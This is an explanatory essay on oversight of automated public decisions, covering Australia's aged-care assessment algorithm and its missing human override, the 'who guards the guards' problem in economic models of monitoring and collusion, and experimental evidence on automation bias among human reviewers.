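Since November 2025, Australia's health department has required assessors to use the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) for older people who want government-funded help at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The eight funding levels are worth from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A mistake of one level can change a person's funding by 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year.

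The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers that the department released under freedom-of-information law, describe how the software sets the funding level. It first assesses what the person can do, then how well their needs are already being met, and finally any "compounding factors" that make the case more complicated than similar cases.

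The complaint is that assessors must accept the result even when they think it is wrong. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised them a way to override it, but the department removed this before the launch. The software still has an override button, which assessors may use to recommend residential care or short-term programmes. The department told them not to use it to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4, and said it would monitor how often they pressed it. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a woman with a progressive neurological disease whose family complained to the Ombudsman after the system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months.

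Nobody knows how many people have received the wrong level of funding. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers receive this funding, so they benefit from higher levels, but their examples may still be accurate.

The department had received 414 requests for internal review by 23 January 2026 and resolved only two of them, according to The Nationals' *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*, a statement from an opposition party. A later count reached 834, and by early June there were 989, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. Liao reports that the department had by then closed 606 of the 989. It had upheld 92 decisions and changed or cancelled 132, while people had withdrawn 215 requests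 and another 102 had no legal standing. These figures add up to 541, so 65 of the closed requests are unexplained. Reviewers therefore changed or cancelled 59% of the decisions they considered on their merits.

The aged care minister, Sam Rae, instead noted in an interview reported by Aged Care Insite that fewer than half a per cent of the 180,000 assessments since November had led to a request for review. Geoff Rowe, who runs an advocacy service for older and disabled people, replied that the low number of requests didn't show that the system worked well. Rowe has a point, because people often don't know how the algorithm decided their level, and an 85-year-old who needs help with washing may not want to start an appeal. But the 59% can't be applied to all assessments either. People with strong cases are probably more likely to ask for a review, so the rate among everyone else could be far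 lower.

The assessors had met the client, so they were in the best position to notice a mistake, and many did. Under the department's rules, an assessor who had typed in a wrong answer could have it corrected. But an assessor who had entered every answer correctly and still thought the result absurd could only tell the client about the right to ask for a review within 28 days.

Taylor Fry, an outside firm the department had hired to review data from 22,002 trial assessments in 2023, also gave it a warning. The firm judged whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. It said it had not examined whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human, and that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Few people in the trial had completed some parts of the assessment, and fewer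 than 3% had taken the test for depression, for example.

By October 2025 the department was preparing answers to questions that assessors might ask, including how anyone could know that the algorithm would get the right result once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement. The suggested answer began with the statement that the algorithm was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments". This seems to misuse the trial, because data can be good enough to build a model from without being evidence that the finished model is right.

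Nothing has yet ended the practice. The Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026, and in June the Inspector-General of Aged Care told senators that she had "very grave concerns" about the missing override, SBS reported. On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore it. The governing Labor party has the votes to block the bill in the House of Representatives, but on the same day Rae conceded that people should be able to get a review in extenuating circumstances, according to Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. In August the Senate passed a motion demanding that the government abolish the tool (Greens, *Labor humiliation*, 2026).

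The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports his finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explaining automated decisions and the other on having a body to audit them. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he also thought the department had not understood important parts of the rules it had drawn up, and perhaps still did not. Anderson recommended a law that would let officials replace a clinically inappropriate result, but the department only noted this recommendation.

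In November a Senate committee also called for an immediate change to the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government expects to open its review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and has promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. As of early December 2026, assessors still cannot override the result.

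### Was opacity really to blame?

Robodebt is an awkward example of opacity because anyone who can divide by 26 can follow its formula. Neither complexity nor a lack of technical skill explains why it lasted. A rival explanation is that the government reversed the burden of proof and ignored its critics. The law required the government to prove that someone owed money, but the scheme presumed a debt and left the person to disprove it with old payslips.

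The timing supports this explanation. Journalists and welfare lawyers were publicly describing the averaging error by January 2017, but the department continued the scheme for almost three more years. If ignorance of the formula had been the main problem, the publicity should have ended the scheme, or at least forced the department to defend its arithmetic.

Still, the department mainly hid evidence that Robodebt was unlawful, and that evidence mattered more than the formula. Hardly anyone outside government knew about the 2014 legal advice, and a person appealing in 2018 had no easy way to learn that Carney had already rejected the same method. With either the advice or Carney's decision, a lawyer could have brought a strong case much sooner, so the secrecy probably prolonged the scheme.

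In Robodebt, the reversed burden of proof seems to have done more damage than the opacity. If the letters had said, "We have assumed that you earned 500 dollars in every fortnight," many people would have spotted the mistake at once, but those without payslips would still have lost. If the department had kept the burden of proof, averaging would have failed even with a secret formula. The burden of proof also determines who suffers when nobody can explain a figure. A government that has to prove a debt has a reason to explain its figure, because an unexplained one should fail. When the person has to disprove the debt instead, the lack of explanation helps the government.

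The same is largely true of MiDAS, where the agency treated a failure to answer its questionnaire as proof of fraud. Its notices withheld the reasons, which made a defence harder, but claimants who never saw the questionnaire could not have answered it even if it had been clear.

In the Dutch case, the officials who checked the model's results could not see how it had produced them. An official who knows only that an application scored highly may start to look for guilt, and cannot tell that citizenship contributed to the score. Parents could not complain of discrimination because the use of nationality was kept secret from them too. But the demand to repay 9,000 euros over a missing 200 came from a reading of the law that officials and judges understood well. A transparent model would have changed who faced that demand, and perhaps made the selection less discriminatory, but it would not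 have made the demand fairer.

Opacity matters in a different way in the dispute over the IAT. Anderson called the tool a "technological black box", while a year earlier a departmental official had written in an email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be right. The calculation is simple enough for a statistician to check, and ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, from Australia's national audit office, calls it a "rules-based algorithm". But the published rules covered only the first two steps and left out the equations for the compounding factors. The department had kept those equations secret and could make the tool less opaque by publishing them. The department released more information on 6 October 2026, though Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's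 results.

Full publication could help show whether the algorithm regularly gives too little to people with dementia, for example, which a single assessor can't tell from her own cases. It would not help an assessor who already believes a result is wrong, because the law would still forbid her to change it.

Even then, the errors would be harder to prove than Robodebt's. A payslip shows what somebody earned in a fortnight, but no document records how much care a person needs, and experts can disagree about it. The Hindustan Times article says the best test would be to follow many people and find out whether the services they received led to good results. The designers instead asked experts to use people's answers to estimate how much support those people would need, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done the fuller study. Anderson's investigation did not test the clinical results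 either, so neither the minister nor his critics can say how often the algorithm is wrong.

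## What does "who watches the watchmen" ask, and does it have an answer?

The question comes from the sixth satire of Juvenal, a Roman poet of the first and second centuries. In lines 347 and 348, a man's friends advise him to lock up his wife and set guards over her. He answers, *sed quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("but who will guard the guards themselves?"), because a clever wife will start with them. Scholars dispute whether Juvenal wrote the lines. In 1899 an Oxford undergraduate, E. O. Winstedt, found a manuscript with a different version of the passage, in which the guards keep quiet about the woman's affairs in exchange for sex with her. They fail because they have made a deal with the person they were supposed to watch, not because they are lazy or stupid. Economists call such deals collusion, and they turn out to be the hardest part of the problem.

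Plato had presented the opposite view about five centuries earlier. In Book III of the *Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians of his ideal city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) reads Glaucon as an optimist who thinks that people can trust their rulers to behave, and Juvenal as a cynic. This reading may overstate Glaucon's optimism, since he was only talking about drink.

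Most people who design institutions have sided with Juvenal, at least as a working assumption. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, quotes David Hume's advice that anyone drawing up a constitution should suppose every man "a knave". The advice makes sense even if not everyone is a knave, because an institution that depends on good people will fail when a bad one gets the job, and nobody can be sure of keeping the bad ones out.

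### The regress as an argument

People often put Juvenal's question as if it answered itself. Written out, the argument behind it is:

1. An overseer is reliable only if another reliable overseer checks it.
2. No overseer checks itself, either directly or through a circle of others.
3. There are only finitely many overseers.
4. Therefore, no overseer is reliable.

Suppose the official who handled Ruth Dacey's claim for help with rent is reliable. Then a reliable reviewer must check the official, a reliable tribunal must check the reviewer, and a reliable court must check the tribunal. Nobody can appear twice in this chain, so eventually there is nobody left to add. The last overseer is therefore unchecked and so unreliable, which makes the one below unreliable, and so on down to the official.

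The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The first is the most doubtful, because it is true only if nobody ever does the job properly without a reliable check. It is easy to accept because people probably do behave worse when nobody is checking, but that is a much weaker claim. Hurwicz rejects the first premise in most of his answers. He also considers guards who watch one another in a circle, which premise 2 rules out.

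### What endless checking would cost

An endless series of checks need not be expensive if each layer checks only a sample. This casts doubt on premise 3, which seems the safest because nobody can hire an infinite number of inspectors. Hurwicz mentions that limit as the reason the regress appears to rule out enforcement.

Say that Ruth's city pays officials 10 euros a file to check 10,000 claims, which comes to 100,000 euros. A second layer rechecks 20% of those files at the same price, which costs 20,000 euros. A third rechecks 20% of the second layer's files for 4,000 euros, and so on. The total, as a multiple of the first layer's cost, is

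1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

All the layers together cost 125,000 euros, only a quarter more than the first alone. With 10,000 claims, the sixth layer would check about three files and the seventh would usually have none.

The total cost of 1.25 assumes that everyone carries out the checks. The inspector with the last three files can approve them unread, because nobody will look at them again. If the inspector one layer down realises this, she has no reason to read hers either. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, proves a version of this for monitors who care only about money: if one monitor in a chain never investigates honestly, none of those below will. An endless chain would have no last inspector, but this wouldn't guarantee honesty. The inspectors might all read their files or all skip them, in either case because the next inspector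 does the same, and we can't tell from the cost which will happen.

### Why good rules do not enforce themselves

Hurwicz analyzes the problem using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists often design rules so that following them leads to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Such rules may seem to need no enforcement, since nobody appears to have a reason to break them.

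Hurwicz thinks this is a mistake, because the calculation includes only the moves that the rules allow. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, gives the example of chess. A losing player can always reach across the board and grab the other king. No book of chess strategy discusses this move, and players refrain from it because it would damage their reputations.

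Hurwicz therefore separates legal strategies from illegal ones and calls the game that includes both the "true game". In Ruth's city, the legal strategies are to read a file and then approve or refuse the claim. Even if the city has set its targets so that deciding correctly is an official's best legal strategy, the official can save ten minutes by refusing the claim without reading the file. The equilibrium among the legal strategies does not protect against this.

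On a strict definition, enforcement succeeds if every illegal strategy is worse for the player than some legal one, whatever the others do. Hurwicz considers this too demanding, because a person who normally obeys the law may not find it worthwhile when everyone else is breaking it. Myerson proposes a weaker test, which is met if obeying is each person's best choice when they expect everyone else to obey. This is more realistic, but the same office, with the same staff and rules, could then settle into either honesty or corruption, because an official who expects colleagues to cover for one another has much less to fear from skipping a file.

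Even if everyone obeys, someone has to make the promised results happen. Hurwicz's example is a pension law, which needs people to find out who qualifies, collect the money and pay it out. He calls this implementation, which requires funds and information as well as punishments.

### Hurwicz's ways out

Some enforcement needs no guard. Hurwicz mentions car parks with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The city could similarly program its software so that an official can't refuse a claim before opening both income figures. This assumes a machine can detect the misconduct. The software can record that the figures were on the screen for a minute, but not whether the official compared them. An official who is friendly with the technician can also have the lock switched off. Hurwicz considers physical devices perhaps the least important of his answers.

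He puts more weight on what he calls "intervenors", people who want the rules kept for their own sake and have the power or standing to make lower-level guardians behave. Intervenors end the regress because they are reliable without a check. He thinks they are rare but real, and gives the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution. In his terms, Glaucon assumed that all guardians were intervenors.

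An intervenor needs both the motive and the power to act, and many people have only the motive. Colleen Taylor warned her department's leaders about Robodebt but had no power to stop it. Even if nobody can bribe the intervenor, the people below her can collude to keep her ignorant, much as officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt.

Suppose there are no intervenors and both the inspectors and their supervisors are corrupt. If the supervisors hold elected office, voters can vote them out, which gives their successors a selfish reason to keep the inspectors honest. Hurwicz calls the voters top-level guardians. They don't need a guard of their own because they are protecting themselves.

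This assumes that elections are free, and that voters know about the abuse and care enough to vote on it. Supervisors and inspectors who collude will try to keep the abuse secret. Voters may also care little when the losses fall on a small or unpopular group. Those who never claim benefits, for example, may not mind if the benefits office is unfair, and may even like the savings.

Unelected officials can also have selfish reasons to enforce the rules. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials could have asked for a cut, but instead they set up a sting operation that led to arrests, helped their careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz infers that ambition was probably enough to motivate them. But this depended on exposing the scheme being worth more to them than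 joining it, which a large enough bribe could have changed.

Hurwicz's last suggestion is a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so three people are enough for everyone to be watched. Hurwicz adds the condition that "watching" must make the other person honest, which assumes much of what he needs to show. Strulovici objects that the circle gives each guard some control over their own watcher. If guard 1 steals, he can threaten to report guard 3 for something unless guard 3 makes guard 2 keep quiet. The three guards could also agree to share the treasure.

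Myerson defends a version of the circle. Rulers throughout history have kept courts or councils, where powerful supporters could see how the ruler treated each of them. If the ruler cheated one, the others would stop trusting him and might rebel, so he had a reason to judge fairly. This explains how a small group at the top can protect its own members, but not why it would protect anyone else. Nobles on a council may trust one another completely and still treat peasants very badly.

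### How large must a penalty be?

The answers that rely on self-interest need cheating to cost more than it earns. Suppose that cheating gains an overseer g, someone catches the cheat with probability 0.2, and the cheat then loses P in total. For someone who cares only about average results, cheating doesn't pay if

0.2 × P ≥ g, so P ≥ g / 0.2 = 5g.

Suppose a software company offers an auditor 10,000 euros to ignore a fault, and the auditor has a one in five chance of being caught. To deter the auditor from accepting, the potential loss must be at least 50,000 euros. If the chance were one in a hundred, it would have to be at least a million. Myerson takes this rule from a 1974 paper by Gary Becker and George Stigler, and concludes that powerful officials need very good pay and privileges so that they have enough to lose.

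No penalty can satisfy the rule for the last checker, because nobody is above them to detect cheating. Their probability of being caught is zero, so their expected penalty is also zero, however large the penalty is.

It also assumes that whoever catches the cheating will report it. Suppose an inspector finds that the auditor took the 10,000 euros. The auditor faces a loss of 50,000 and offers the inspector 15,000 to keep quiet. If the inspector accepts, the auditor's expected cost is 0.2 × 15,000 = 3,000 euros, and cheating pays again. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, point out that bribes weaken deterrence because they cost less than the penalties they replace, and that the state may be unable to compensate by raising the penalties. A higher penalty gives the auditor more to fear, but it also increases the bribe the auditor would be willing to pay.

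The inspector takes a risk too. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra observe in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* that an official bargaining over a bribe has to consider that someone may catch him taking it and he may then have to offer a bribe himself, so the regress returns as a series of bribes.

Becker and Stigler proposed funding the large rewards by having candidates for a powerful office pay a deposit, which they would get back on retirement if they had behaved well. Myerson objects that whoever runs the scheme could then convict honest officials, keep their deposits and sell the posts again.

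Rewards for exposing cheats run into a similar difficulty. In Strulovici's model, each monitor can investigate the one before, but investigating takes effort and may miss the truth, and neighbours in the chain can strike deals. To prevent a cover-up, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the penalty that person faces. But a reward of 50,000 euros tempts the monitor to make an accusation without investigating, and since the next monitor won't always detect this, the penalty for a false accusation must exceed 50,000 euros. Exposing a false accusation must then earn an even larger reward. Strulovici proves that if there is any upper limit on rewards, honest investigation is impossible at every level.

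This is a worst case, since the monitors in the model have no conscience and any two neighbours can easily collude. Strulovici takes the result as evidence of how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. That seems right, and it puts him closer to Glaucon than one would expect of a theorist of corruption. How the overseers are arranged also matters. In *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*, Mishra finds that several corruptible supervisors watching the same person tend to produce less corruption than one supervisor watching another, presumably because it is harder to bribe two people who may each report you than one. The overall result is not necessarily better, however.

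### Testing the monitor

A more practical proposal is to test overseers with cases whose answer is already known. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes monitors responsible for their own monitoring, even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see what they found.

Rahman's 2010 draft introduces the idea with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, pays Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he can't be sure of his wage unless he counts.

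The same method could apply to benefit claims. Suppose an official values the effort of checking a file at one euro, and the city secretly inserts a typing error into one file in 20. Following Rahman's formula, the city pays 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05 euros, for correctly passing an unaltered file, and 1 / 0.05 = 20 euros for catching a planted error. An official who checks every file earns an average of two euros per file, or one euro after subtracting the effort. Passing every file unread also earns about one euro per file (0.95 × 1.05), as does flagging every file unread (0.05 × 20). Checking and guessing are equally good at these rates, so if the city pays slightly more, checking is better.

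Employers and governments already use planted cases. Rahman mentions mystery shoppers, images of bombs on airport X-ray screens, and wallets of marked money that police investigators dropped near patrol officers to see who would hand them in. An independent party can instead check auditors by repeating some of their measurements, as researchers arranged for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

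Rahman admits that the contract doesn't prevent collusion, because anyone who knows which cases are tests can tell the monitor. This happened at San Francisco International Airport, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US airport officials cheated on screening tests*. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and a private security company had compromised nearly a year's worth of undercover tests. Staff followed the testers on surveillance cameras and radioed their descriptions to the screeners, sometimes adding how the testers had hidden the contraband.

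Airport tests also differ from Rahman's contract in purpose. TSA's *Covert Testing* describes their purpose as finding weaknesses in the whole system, not judging individual officers. That may be sensible, but it doesn't give screeners Bob's reason to pay attention, which is that his wage depends on the answer.

Taken literally, Ann's deal has a flaw. If a waiter steals from the till, Bob will find a mismatch that Ann didn't cause, and he will lose his wage for reporting it. The error in Ruth's file would raise the same problem, since the city did not plant it. The city would have to investigate unexpected reports before deciding whether to pay, and it would need someone else to do that investigation honestly.

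Rahman's method can make a monitor work for Ann, the principal, but it also depends on her honestly wanting to know about mismatches. A benefits office that saves money whenever it refuses a claim could plant plenty of false claims and no wrongful refusals. Its officials would become very good at catching cheats but no better at noticing people like Ruth.

### Overseers who lack the skill

All these models concern people who could do the job but might choose not to, but overseers of automated decisions are often unable to do it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) addresses both problems.

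Laux calls someone a first-degree overseer if they could change a decision as it is made, and a second-degree overseer if they can only correct it afterwards. The official who refused Ruth's claim is a first-degree overseer, while the colleague who reviewed the refusal and the tribunal are second-degree overseers. On Facebook, a moderator who decides whether to remove a post is a first-degree overseer, and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree one. The programmers who decide how high a score must be to count as suspicious also influence every later decision, so Laux would give them some oversight duties in certain cases.

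Both kinds of overseer can lack competence or have bad incentives, but in different ways. The official may not understand what a score of 87 means, and has forty files to clear. An auditor may lack the statistical training to detect a bias against one group, and may also want the company to hire her again next year. A penalty of five times the gain might make the auditor more honest, but it won't give her the training she needs to detect the bias.

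Laux's remedy is to build distrust into the institution. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust partly because their rules assume that officials may abuse it. Elections, courts and limited terms all reflect this suspicion. Laux adapts it into six principles for oversight:

- **Justification:** an agency should explain why it uses the system and why its overseers are up to the job, preferably with tests of how well they perform.
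- **Periodical mandates:** auditors should rotate, so that they depend less on pleasing one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people should decide together, because it is harder to corrupt all of them and their individual biases may cancel out.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single body should hold all the power to oversee, and the bodies that share it should have similar technical skill.
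- **Justiciability and accountability:** people should be able to appeal, and perhaps to sue an overseer who was negligent.
- **Transparency:** the public should know how the oversight works, how well it performs, and whether a person is really involved.

Laux judges that these principles help more reliably with incentives than with competence, and that some of them conflict. An auditor who has to leave after three years may go just as she has learned how the system works. People in groups can also make one another's mistakes worse. The draft of the EU's AI Act that Laux examined required two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Laux notes that combining only two opinions usually doesn't improve a judgement, and suggests adding a third person if that was the aim.

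Institutionalised distrust makes each overseer answer to several others, preferably with different interests, instead of relying on a final overseer whom everyone can trust. An auditor who hopes for another contract, a court that never deals with the company and a journalist looking for a story are unlikely to agree on a cover-up. This seems the best available reply to Juvenal, because it makes collusion harder without assuming that any one of them is exceptionally virtuous. But it only makes abuse less likely to succeed, and someone still has to be willing to act on what they find.

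### What opacity adds

Overseers also have to be able to find errors. Nobody can fairly blame an overseer for missing an error she could not see, and most answers to Juvenal's question depend on someone being able to assign blame.

Without the two income figures, a careful official and a lazy one would probably both have refused Ruth's claim, and their records would look the same. Rahman proves more generally that no scheme of payments can prevent a lapse that benefits the monitor and leaves no trace in anything anyone reports. Planted cases don't help either unless the overseer can detect what was planted. An AI program that checks another has the same difficulty if it receives only the score.

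Opacity also weakens reputation, which might otherwise keep people honest without a formal overseer. In an essay that Labaree (2026) reposted in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, Julie Lie-Panis argues that institutions can escape the regress by turning a hard problem of cooperation into an easier one. People may cheat when a lot of money is at stake, but most will contribute a little to keeping an institution going if others can see whether they do. If the chance of being observed falls below a certain level, reputation stops working and cooperation collapses.

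An opaque system can therefore produce the same results as collusion even when nobody colludes. Nobody bribed the two officials who handled Ruth's claim, and neither had to lie. Some overseers may even prefer not to see too much, because they would be at fault for missing an error in income figures they had opened, but would have an excuse if they never had the figures.

Punishing overseers for every error they miss, including those they couldn't see, would remove the excuse, but it would be unfair. Sensible people might also refuse the job or flag every file to protect themselves. It would be better to ask who decided what the overseer could see. Ruth's city chose to show its officials the score without the figures, and a tribunal can ask it to justify that choice.

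## Can a person reviewing the machine's output catch its mistakes?

Many organisations have a person review an automated decision system's output before it takes effect. The EU will make this a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, asylum and criminal justice. According to the National Law Review, overseers must be able to understand and question the output, and to disregard or reverse it where appropriate. The EU has postponed these duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027.

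Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgement should have led to a different answer. An official would show automation bias by refusing Ruth Dacey's claim because it scored 87, even with the two conflicting income figures on the screen. Psychologists call this an error of commission. Letting a false claim through because the software did not flag it would be an error of omission.

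Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act requires the provider to make overseers aware of it, but many of its causes are under the deployer's control. The company that built the scoring tool can change the screen or add a warning, but the city decides that an official must clear forty files in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. They also worry that providers will simply tell overseers that automation bias exists. They want the Act's accompanying technical standards to draw on current research and to hold both providers and deployers responsible.

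A breach would also be hard to prove. One refusal can't show that the official deferred to the score, because she might have refused the claim anyway, and for many decisions nobody can say what the unbiased answer would have been. The duty could also backfire if a provider protected itself by designing the tool to make overseers doubt it, because they would then overturn good decisions along with bad ones.

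### Biased advice in hiring

A hiring experiment at the University of Washington gives striking evidence that reviewers follow a machine. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited people online to choose candidates for interview and analysed 1,526 choices by 528 of them. Each time, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who rejected that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

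For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no AI recommendations favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on how real language models ranked résumés, it favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

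The experiment didn't test whether people can catch a clear mistake. The four main candidates were equally good, so a participant with no preference could reasonably have used the AI's advice to break the tie. The AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate, and Wilson and colleagues excluded the trials in which someone picked him. They also discarded about 430 trials because of an error in the recommendations. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on the result.

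The EU's Joint Research Centre avoided one of these limits by testing 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. If they had been filtering out the discrimination, they should have rejected the discriminatory advice more often. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not bias over nationality. In interviews, professionals described putting their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

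Experience might not help much here because a recruiter looks at one shortlist at a time, and a shortlist with two white candidates and one Black candidate is ordinary. The bias becomes visible only when an auditor counts the results of several hundred shortlists. These two experiments are therefore good evidence that individual review won't remove discrimination from a hiring tool, but weaker evidence about whether a reviewer can spot a wrong number.

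### Mistakes with a right answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people reviewing an AI's output catch its mistakes. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it that the AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew every right answer.

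Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved a miscopied or invented figure, and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a real figure from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The error in Ruth's income, 260 euros instead of 1,260, is easy to catch. If the official had seen the paper form beside the typed figure, she would probably have noticed the missing digit, though participants missed nearly one in five errors of this kind. A wrong weight inside the scoring tool would be much harder to notice, because the official would have to know how the tool was supposed to work.

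Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a 75-pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best. If they were, paying them more would not have helped them understand the rules. Laux distinguishes this problem of competence from the problem of incentives.

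Reviewers can also make a system worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to complete a prediction task with a recommendation from an algorithm or from another person. Some participants had to accept the recommendation, while others could adjust it. People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust it, but the decisions became less accurate. Participants were also less likely to intervene when the recommendation was least accurate.

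A simple calculation shows how review can reduce accuracy. Suppose a tool decides 10,000 claims and gets 95% right, leaving 500 errors. A reviewer who catches 31% of them corrects 155. But she also sees the 9,500 correct decisions, and if she wrongly overturns just 2% of those, she adds 190 new errors. The office now has 535 wrong decisions instead of 500. In general, if the tool is right with probability a, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct decisions, review improves accuracy only if

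(1 − a) × c > a × s.

If the machine is right 95% of the time and the reviewer catches 31% of its errors, she can wrongly change at most about 1.6% of its correct decisions before she adds more errors than she removes. If she catches 82% of the errors, the limit is about 4.3%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. For example, a city might accept some extra overpayments to prevent wrongful refusals.

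The same inequality makes review harder to justify as tools improve, because there are fewer errors to catch. People also seem to become less watchful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies.

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen published experiments in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend or miss a court date. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't reliably judge how accurate the algorithm was.

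### Reviewers who did not follow the machine

Studies of people doing their real jobs are more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. After the county introduced the tool, a larger share of the families that staff chose to investigate received services, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Other changes in the county could have contributed to that improvement, but they are less likely to explain why staff treated correct and incorrect scores differently.

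Later research on the same hotline found that staff also made the results less unequal. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, report that the gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation was 9%, but would have been 20% if staff had followed the algorithm alone. But overrides can also make results more unequal. The same paper cites a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

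Lee and colleagues ran an experiment during a real admissions season at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission with similar accuracy but gave different scores, on a scale of one to ten, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. If officers deferred to the score, applicants should have been noticeably more likely to get in when officers saw the higher of their two scores.

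Applicants whose higher score happened to be shown were not admitted at a detectably higher rate. Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a margin of error running from about −0.2 to +1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the top of that range would mean the higher score raised someone's chances by about a quarter. The two scores usually differed by only one or two points.

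The university had told officers to treat the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and they also had essays and recommendation letters to read. Lee and colleagues accept that officers may have given the score little weight. Ignoring a tool keeps a reviewer from being misled by it, but it isn't oversight.

Kahn and colleagues' study of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, is harder to interpret. They asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, cadets usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 similarly educated young people from nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for the other group. Both groups "rejected" correct advice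 far more often, cadets in 44% of rounds and the others in 45%, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as a reluctance to trust algorithms.

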